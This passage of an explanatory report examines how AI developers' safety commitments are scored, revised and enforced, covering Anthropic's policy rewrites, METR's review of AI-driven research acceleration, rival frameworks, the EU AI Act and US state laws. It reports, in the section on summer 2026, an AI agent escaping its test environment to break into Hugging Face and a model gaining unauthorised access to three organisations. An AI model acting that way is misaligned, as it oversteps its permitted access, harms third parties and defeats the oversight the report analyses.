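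The reviewers found that companies rarely put numbers on their thresholds and that almost none had a truly independent review of their safety tests. They also judged that four leading developers had weakened their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting alternative.

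A company can get a poor grade in this index without having broken a promise. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. No company had promised to do either in Seoul. Even the lack of independent reviews isn't clearly a breach, because the Seoul signatories had agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The experts also decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

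Four companies appear in all three assessments.

| | Wang and colleagues: public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | Stelling and colleagues: quality of the safety framework | Future of Life Institute: overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |

OpenAI's scores of 83 and 33 per cent measure different things. The first counts topics on which OpenAI could show at least a modest step, while the second compares its written policy with the standards of much older industries. If a government had promised to legislate should the leading companies score below 50 per cent, all four would have passed on the first measure and failed on the second.

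The German justice minister also had to choose between two removal rates, but both at least measured what the platforms had done. A company can raise the score Wang and colleagues give it by publishing more documents, and the score Stelling and colleagues give it by writing a stricter policy, without making any model safer. A government that wanted to base a trigger on such scores would also need to verify the companies' conduct, and to choose the measure before the companies signed.

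### What would prove a promise broken?

METR quotes a typical vague commitment from Amazon's framework. When evaluations show that a model has crossed a "Critical Capability Threshold", for instance by helping people make chemical weapons, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards".

A critic who accused Amazon of breaking this promise would first have to show that the model had crossed the threshold. The best evidence would be Amazon's own test results, which it doesn't have to publish in full. An outside laboratory could run a similar test, but Amazon might dispute the method. If Amazon's tests were too weak to detect a crossing, the duty to add safeguards would never arise.

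The critic would then have to show that the safeguards weren't "appropriate". Suppose Amazon added a filter that stopped 90 per cent of dangerous requests. Whether that is enough depends on what the other 10 per cent could do, and the promise sets no required percentage. Even if someone used the model in an attack, Amazon could reply that the filter had seemed appropriate at the time. The only conclusive evidence would be internal records showing that staff knew the model had crossed the threshold and that the company released it without any new safeguards. An outsider would probably need a whistleblower or a court order to get those records.

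Amazon could make the promise much easier to check by committing, say, to have an outside laboratory confirm before release that the filter stops 99 per cent of requests in an agreed test. The laboratory's report would then show whether Amazon had kept its word. This wouldn't prove that 99 per cent was safe enough, but critics could publicly debate the figure before the model was released.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) records that Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI "substantially accelerating" research and development. A later version refers only to "historical rates". The pace of research would have been difficult to measure anyway, but without the example critics don't know even roughly how much acceleration would count as substantial.

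Anthropic has made a much more precise promise about its Frontier Compliance Framework. It has promised to publish a changelog, including its reasons for the change, within 30 days of any material update. If Anthropic removed a safety test from the framework on 1 March, the entry would be due by 31 March. To prove a breach, a critic would need dated copies of the text from before and after the change, and a copy of the changelog from 1 April without the entry. Anthropic might argue that a change wasn't "material", which would be plausible for a corrected spelling mistake but not for a deleted test.

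This promise is precise partly because it concerns documentation, and people can agree on what 30 days means far more easily than on what makes a model safe enough. The wording also closely follows a California law, although the changelog goes beyond what that law requires.

By July 2026 Anthropic's changelog described four versions of the document, but Zhu found that the company had removed the first three from the portal where it had published them. Readers could therefore check Anthropic's account of its changes against the earlier texts only if they had saved their own copies.

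## How AI developers' commitments are reviewed and revised

A company that publishes a safety framework can also revise it, sometimes removing a commitment before having to act on it. The frameworks still contain a private version of review-triggered hardening, in which the company commits to stronger safeguards if its models reach a capability threshold. In the paint example, a ministry reviewed the measurements and parliament passed the ban. An AI developer decides for itself whether a threshold has been reached and imposes the safeguards itself, though it also bears their cost.

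Anthropic published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Early versions of the RSP sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The models of 2023 needed ASL-2, and a model that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons needed ASL-3. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

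### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the ASL-3 safeguards switched on as a precaution, because its tests couldn't rule out that the model would help with biological weapons. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic also tightened security for the model's weights.

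Anthropic (2026) credited the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, and wrote that it had managed ASL-3 at reasonable cost. A rule from 2023 led to new safeguards in 2025 without a law or accident forcing them. Other developers added similar safeguards that year, so Anthropic might have done the same without a policy, though a company with no written threshold would have found it easier to wait for proof.

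Anthropic also changed the standard eight days before the release, when it would have to meet it. Version 2.2 of the policy narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. In its public log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor change. The change may have been sensible, since protecting weights from a developer's own expert staff is very hard. Still, a sensible regulator would not let a company redefine a standard a week before being tested against it.

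According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document of that name, Anthropic later disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The disclosure counts in favour of Anthropic's reporting, but for eleven months the safeguards were weaker than the company believed.

### When the company breaks its own rule

In October 2024, a year after the policy's first version, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month interval ended. In another area, its tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy, which was meant to ensure that a model six times larger in scale would not cross a threshold unnoticed.

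In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six because rushed tests tend to underestimate a model's capabilities. It also wrote that nobody could yet predict the safety margin with confidence. Neither lapse did much harm, and few companies publish a list of their lapses, but both times Anthropic changed the rule to fit its practice. A regulator might also have extended the interval, but it would probably have asked first why a company building such models couldn't test them on time.

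### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the research threshold then in force. That threshold was the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case", a document that sets out the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explains how the company has dealt with them. It published a report on sabotage risks anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

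Two weeks later it abolished the threshold. The timing looks bad, although Anthropic must have been working on so complete a rewrite for some time. Version 3.0 changed the policy in these ways:

- Anthropic no longer implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable.
- Protection against theft of the weights by a state became an "industry-wide recommendation", which Anthropic would promote but not follow regardless of its rivals.
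- One new research threshold replaced two old ones. A model would cross it by compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic no longer had to write an affirmative case.
- Every three to six months, the company would publish a risk report on its released models, and on internal ones that added significant risk.
- It would also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of concrete goals on which it would openly grade itself. These were not "hard commitments".

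The ASL-3 safeguards stayed in place. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it had strong evidence that they worked better and cost about the same.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic attributed the change partly to inconclusive tests. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

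Anthropic had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments to act, but it wrote that they had moved slowly and that politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It added that no single company could implement some of the safeguards for later models alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers the highest of its five security levels "currently not possible" and says reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

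Ambiguous tests are an argument for precaution, and Anthropic responded to the same ambiguity with precaution in May 2025. They don't explain why it needed to remove the consequence. The point about RAND is stronger, but it concerns level 5, while the standard Anthropic moved into its recommendations was level 4.

Williams and Freund also report a stronger argument, that if Anthropic pauses alone, less careful companies will take the lead, and Anthropic will lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic would then be like the firm in Dawson and Segerson's example that makes all the cuts while its rival does nothing, except that Anthropic's rivals would also overtake it. The old policy's second defect was that it gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could lead to a very expensive safeguard or a pause.

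#### Was it a broken promise?

Critics complained that Anthropic had dropped its central commitment as soon as it might have mattered. The company has a partial defence in the text of the old policy. Even the first version let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version greatly widened this exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the problem by pressing the US government to regulate.

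This exception was in a footnote. Many people believed the pause was binding, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, called the move away from the implied promise the biggest change in that version. The fairest criticism is therefore that Anthropic let people believe a conditional promise was unconditional for over two years, and gained a reputation from it.

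Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They saw the options as keeping the promise and falling behind, keeping it and using the exception, or dropping it openly and offering something else, and they preferred the last. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they valued the reports on internal models, which no other developer published in a structured way.

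They also had serious objections. A pause would have alarmed the public and governments, but a report that finds the risk too high and explains why the company is going ahead will not have the same effect. Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. It could have promised minimum spending or staffing for the roadmap without waiting for anyone else. They worried that other companies would copy the retreat without the reporting.

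The new design at least follows the older literature's sound principle that a moderate sanction people will use can work better than a drastic one they won't. Anthropic had less reason to deny crossing a threshold once the consequences were milder. But if the consequences are so mild that the company never minds triggering them, the threshold does little more than produce information.

### Four more versions in five months

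Anthropic's log shows version 3.1 taking effect on 2 April, 3.2 on 29 April, 3.3 on 26 May and 3.4 on 8 July. The German states took nine years to change a rule on filter programs. A company can act far faster, whether to correct an error or to remove an inconvenient duty.

Version 3.1 clarified that doubling the rate of progress meant progress in the models' overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Anthropic said this didn't significantly change the substance, but a calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows a large difference between the two readings. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its study of Anthropic.

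Capabilities improve through more computing power and through better algorithms. If computing power grows only at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the computing power doesn't grow any faster, the effective amount of work must rise by the square of that figure:

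*2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times*

Cotra roughly estimates that doubling progress in the autumn of 2026 would take ten times the productivity, partly because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A threshold of doubled productivity would therefore have triggered much earlier than one of doubled progress.

The log also records some stronger oversight. Under version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent Anthropic's public mission in its governance, may ask for an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that the Trust did not use this power for the August 2026 report and thinks it should next time.

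The roadmap has produced visible results, though some goals were easy to reach. By April Anthropic had met its goal of launching ambitious security research projects, which required only that it launch them, and it then replaced that goal with more detailed ones. A harder goal was to build an internal method for bypassing its own weapons classifiers that was at least as effective as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with the outsiders' findings. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but the goal had a deadline and a benchmark, unlike the White House commitments.

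### When a rival goes ahead

In April 2025, ten months before version 3.0, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The revision also introduced reports on safeguards and removed persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tracks under the framework.

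In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommends certain safeguards to the whole industry, and its own use of them may depend on what other developers do. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations are similar. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that can manipulate people on a large scale and extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

Meta's framework of February 2025 includes a comparison with rivals in its threshold for stopping development. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on its list if it couldn't reduce the risk. The threshold no longer applies once a competitor's model gives the same help.

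xAI replaced a draft with a full framework in August 2025 and put numbers in it, which is rare. Its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about dangerous subjects, and should lie in fewer than half the cases in a test that pressures them to be dishonest. Outsiders could check both figures. They could also object that a model which lies 49 per cent of the time would pass.

| Revision | Tightened | Loosened |
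|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Better tracking of compliance | Tests every six months instead of three; wider exception for rivals' conduct |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | | Security standard covers fewer insiders |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Risk reports, public roadmap, promise to try to match better safeguards | Pause commitment, security against states, affirmative case |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | Trust can request outside review | |
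| OpenAI, April 2025 | Reports on safeguards | Persuasion no longer tracked; exception for rivals' conduct |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 and later | Threshold for manipulation, more internal reviews | Example of a doubled research pace removed |

Companies have tightened mainly their commitments on disclosure and loosened mainly those on what they must do. The Future of Life Institute's experts likewise judged in July 2026 that four leading developers had weakened their pledges to pause.

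When several companies have exceptions for rivals, one company's use of its exception can give another a reason to use its own. For example, if two developers are close to the same threshold and neither can see the other's safeguards, one may conclude that the other's are weaker and relax its own. The other can then cite that decision to relax its safeguards too. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards could raise standards in the same way, but only if companies publish enough for competitors to recognise which safeguards are better.

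The exceptions are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge to hold back unsafe models. All five companies signed that pledge, and it makes no allowance for what a competitor does.

### METR's view from inside

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports on increasingly generous terms. In May 2026, it examined the part of the February report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were loosely framed.

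In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version of its August report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions, but a reviewer who needs permission to publish is in a weak position even if the company behaves well.

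METR had much closer access to Anthropic for its next study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

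#### A measurement on both sides of the line

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and had been gaining 29 points a year since then.

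The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

Sampling error alone could put this result on either side of the trigger, which is set at 2, so somebody has to decide whether Anthropic has crossed it. Twitter's 1 per cent removal rate in the German tests was not ambiguous in this way. Cotra thought from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the trigger.

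#### What the August report left out

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

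METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

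The public statement was therefore literally defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would have taken "not yet" to mean that the company was some distance away, when Anthropic had evidence that it might already be there. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this, but METR could because it had both versions.

#### The missing evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, reveal that there were redactions and indicate whether its findings depended on them.

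Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because details of how to speed up AI research could make the whole field more dangerous. Those details would also help Anthropic's competitors commercially, and readers can't tell which concern led to a particular deletion. The European car makers' agreement kept each company's emissions out of official reports for a similar reason.

Anthropic also controlled part of the scope of METR's study. *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that the contract included a check on how Anthropic divided its computing power, but Anthropic withdrew it. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement more than was desirable.

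Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and would accept the redactions if it could not have happened without them. He also suggested that Congress demand the full report. That would let the people who need the evidence to make a decision see it without giving it to competitors who would profit from it, and the company would no longer decide who sees what.

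### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic announced the result in the prospectus for its share sale, an unusual place to do so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording through three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not on the behaviour of current models.

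METR had published its assessment five days earlier. The outside review may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic's warning of 2 November came before the publication, so it can't have been a response to the public reaction. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

The day before the final amendment, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the July version of the policy includes two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for a single model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to that. The second is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubled pace of progress across its models, provided that AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase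 and the trend is likely to bring further acceleration.

The word "expects" makes this a better trigger than many in the older arrangements. Scores for finished models reflect research that is already over, so a company that waits for them will always act late. The European Commission saved about three years by acting on a forecast that the car makers would fail. But the Commission worked from published yearly averages, whereas METR lists Anthropic's forecasts among the evidence it could not share. Anthropic also didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

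#### What followed

The policy commits Anthropic to pursue a set of goals once it meets this threshold:

- It records all critical AI development work centrally and uses AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models.
- It carries out ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended.
- It makes its internal search for ways around its safeguards more effective than its reward programmes for outsiders.
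- It describes its progress and findings in risk reports, subject to outside review.

Anthropic reported reaching the goal on internal testing in October, five weeks before it declared the threshold met. The central records would substantially change how the company works and could give an auditor something to inspect. In the filing, Anthropic wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

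Under the 2025 policy, a model capable of this much acceleration would have required protection against theft by states. Anthropic would also have had to write its affirmative case at the lower research threshold. But the policy applied to what a model could already do, so an expectation about future models might not have triggered these requirements yet.

On 30 November, the company went further than these goals require. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Anthropic chose to pause nine months after removing the implied promise to do so. Version 3.1 had explicitly kept the company free to pause, and it is equally free to end the pause.

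A pause in releases does not by itself slow the research inside Anthropic that the threshold measures, because staff can use a model before the public gets it. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable but argued for a slower pace. He proposed laws requiring risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded in companies, along with limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He described Anthropic's own measures as voluntary first steps that it hoped to formalise over time. The July version of the policy was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

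## The laws that stand behind AI safety commitments

Anthropic can end its pause in releases at any time, but laws make some other commitments harder for developers to abandon. Under the EU's AI Act, companies with the most advanced models must assess and reduce severe risks. A California law lets the state penalise a large developer that departs from its own published framework. The AI Act is closer to review-triggered hardening because it provides for a voluntary code, an evaluation of that code, and a power to impose binding rules if the code is inadequate.

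### The AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models that may pose "systemic risks" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks among these risks. Providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm WSGR.

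A duty to "reduce systemic risks" is about as general as the GDPR's duty to take appropriate security measures. The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted in consultation with developers, campaign groups and governments. It came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline in the Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

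A signatory can point to the code to show that it complies with the Act. Other companies must show this another way and can expect more requests for information (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission can also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta must still obey the AI Act, just as a company that has not joined a GDPR code must still obey the GDPR.

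The code also changes who can check a company's promises. A signatory with a systemic-risk model must write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Mistral had published no framework by June 2026, despite its pledge in Seoul, so the Office may know more about Mistral's safeguards than the public does.

### A review without a date

The Act requires the authorities to assess whether the code covers the legal duties and to regularly evaluate whether it is achieving its objectives. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate on 1 August 2025, three weeks after its publication. No company had yet reported on its experience with the code, so the Commission and the Board could judge only the text. In Schulz and Held's terms, they had done the adequacy check but not yet the compliance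 check.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended these provisions in July 2026. The Commission now assesses the code's adequacy itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. Under the earlier text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, the AI Office and the Board shared this task.

The amendment also removed one way of hardening the code. The Commission could previously have approved the code and given it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act didn't explain this term, but one reading was that every provider, including Meta, would have had to use the code to show compliance.

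The amended *Article 56* keeps the main fallback, under which the Commission "may provide" common rules for how companies must fulfil their duties if the code proves inadequate. It can do this through an implementing act, which needs the approval of a committee of member-state representatives but not a new law from the Parliament and the Council. The Commission would also have the code's text to start from, whereas when the printer industry's voluntary agreement failed, it had the power to regulate but still had to work out what the rules should be.

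The trigger is much weaker. Article 56 doesn't define "adequate" or set a date for the next evaluation, and the word "may" allows the Commission to find the code inadequate and do nothing. The Commission also organised the drafting of the code it now has to judge, although outside experts wrote it.

Whether the fallback still exists is open to some dispute. The relevant sentence begins with a deadline of 2 August 2025 for finishing the code, then gives inadequacy as an alternative ground for using the fallback. A company's lawyer could argue that the deadline applies to both grounds, so the fallback lapsed once the Commission had approved the code. The more natural reading is that the deadline applies only to finishing the code, because regular evaluation would otherwise have little purpose.

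Common rules are meant as a fallback for a code that is too weak. They would add little if the code is good but OpenAI ignores it, because the Commission can already act against OpenAI under the Act. To do that, it needs evidence about the company and the will to use its ordinary powers.

### The first four months of enforcement

Companies had to obey the new duties from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Until then, it depended on companies' goodwill. OpenAI voluntarily gave it access to a new model, while the Commission spent months trying to get access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesman said the Commission would secure access, if needed, once it had its powers.

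| Power | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Demand documents and answers | Requests to more than 30 companies |
| Evaluation | Demand access to a model, including its source code | None |
| Measures | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fines | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

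For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent of turnover would be more than €9 billion. The detailed procedure for evaluations and fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Most concerned copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the developers of some of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

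Companies publish little about these subjects, but the Commission can now ask about them. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. It can also fine a company for a misleading answer.

#### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. The AI Office questioned both companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

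*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts testing before a company puts a model on the market, and the incidents happened during tests, so coverage may depend on whether each model was already on the market. If the exemption applies, the Commission can demand safeguards in a finished product but may have no power over the tests in which that product's predecessor attacked someone.

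In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a decision might slip into January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

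This is about as fast as the Commission moved under the Digital Services Act, where it opened proceedings against X four months after the law began to apply to the largest platforms. It issued its first fine two years later. At that pace, a fine for the incidents of July 2026 would come around the end of 2028. Anthropic revised its safety policy four times in five months of 2026, so the Commission could well rule on safeguards that the company had replaced long before.

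#### Making one company's promise binding

The Commission can also intervene before imposing a fine. Before requiring a company to act, it can discuss the problem with the company. If the company offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, in which companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct.

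This may be the most useful form of hardening in the Act. Suppose the Commission finds that a developer tests its hacking agents on computers with a poorly secured internet connection. The developer offers to cut the connection and let an outside laboratory inspect the setup before each test. Once the Commission makes the offer binding, the developer can't withdraw it when a competitor does something riskier, even though many safety frameworks would allow that.

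The European Commission also prefers to start with discussion. In an official Q&A, it calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps formal powers for cases where these aren't enough. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, as long as companies believe the Commission will escalate.

### Can the AI Office carry out its threats?

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, according to Soares. Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission wanted another 38 people, but hiring them depends on the EU budget for 2027. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

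METR's study of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. By that rough measure, a quarter of the Office's safety staff, doing nothing else, could complete about 15 such studies a year, enough for every frontier developer in Europe and the United States. However, a legal investigation of an unwilling company would take far more work, and the safety staff have many other tasks.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI therefore wants the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. She thinks the first three to six months of enforcement, a period ending by about February 2027, will set the tone for years.

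The July amendments require the EU to give the Office "adequate resources", but without overriding the budget procedure, so they don't guarantee any extra posts. They also expanded the Office's job to include supervising many AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms.

American trade policy could be a bigger obstacle than staffing. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" after it fined Google €890 million under a different law in July 2026. Most frontier developers are American, and an EU recall of one company's main product could provoke a trade dispute. A moderate fine or a binding commitment is easier to defend, so companies should probably take the threat of either more seriously than the threat of a recall.

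### American states: write a framework and follow it

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. California was the first state to pass a frontier AI law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

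California law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside evaluators and protection of model weights. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

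These laws turn a company's own promise into a legal duty, which is a fairly pure form of hardening. But the state doesn't decide how strict the promise must be.

Suppose a developer's framework says that it will release a model only if a filter stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests in an agreed test. If the filter stops 95 per cent and the developer releases the model anyway, California can take it to court. If the developer first changes the figure to 95, it has complied, provided it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. On a literal reading, it could change the figure on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March.

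SB 53 allows developers to weaken their promises, though it makes doing so more embarrassing. If the law had been in force, Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, but it would have had to give its reasons, and critics could have answered them.

A $1 million fine is only 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. The maximum EU fine for the same company would be at least €15 million. The attorney general's ability to demand internal records in a lawsuit may matter more than the fines, because outsiders can rarely prove a breach without those records.

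#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers under it. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act also applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish frameworks. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

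In July 2026, Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

The audits would address the largest weakness in the American system. California learns of a broken promise if the company admits it, an employee reports it or an incident reveals it. Anthropic's classifiers had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. A yearly audit might have found it sooner, but an auditor who read only the company's own records might have missed it for just as long. How well the audits work will depend largely on how far auditors can test the systems directly and whether they can afford to lose a client.

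### Why Anthropic has a separate compliance document

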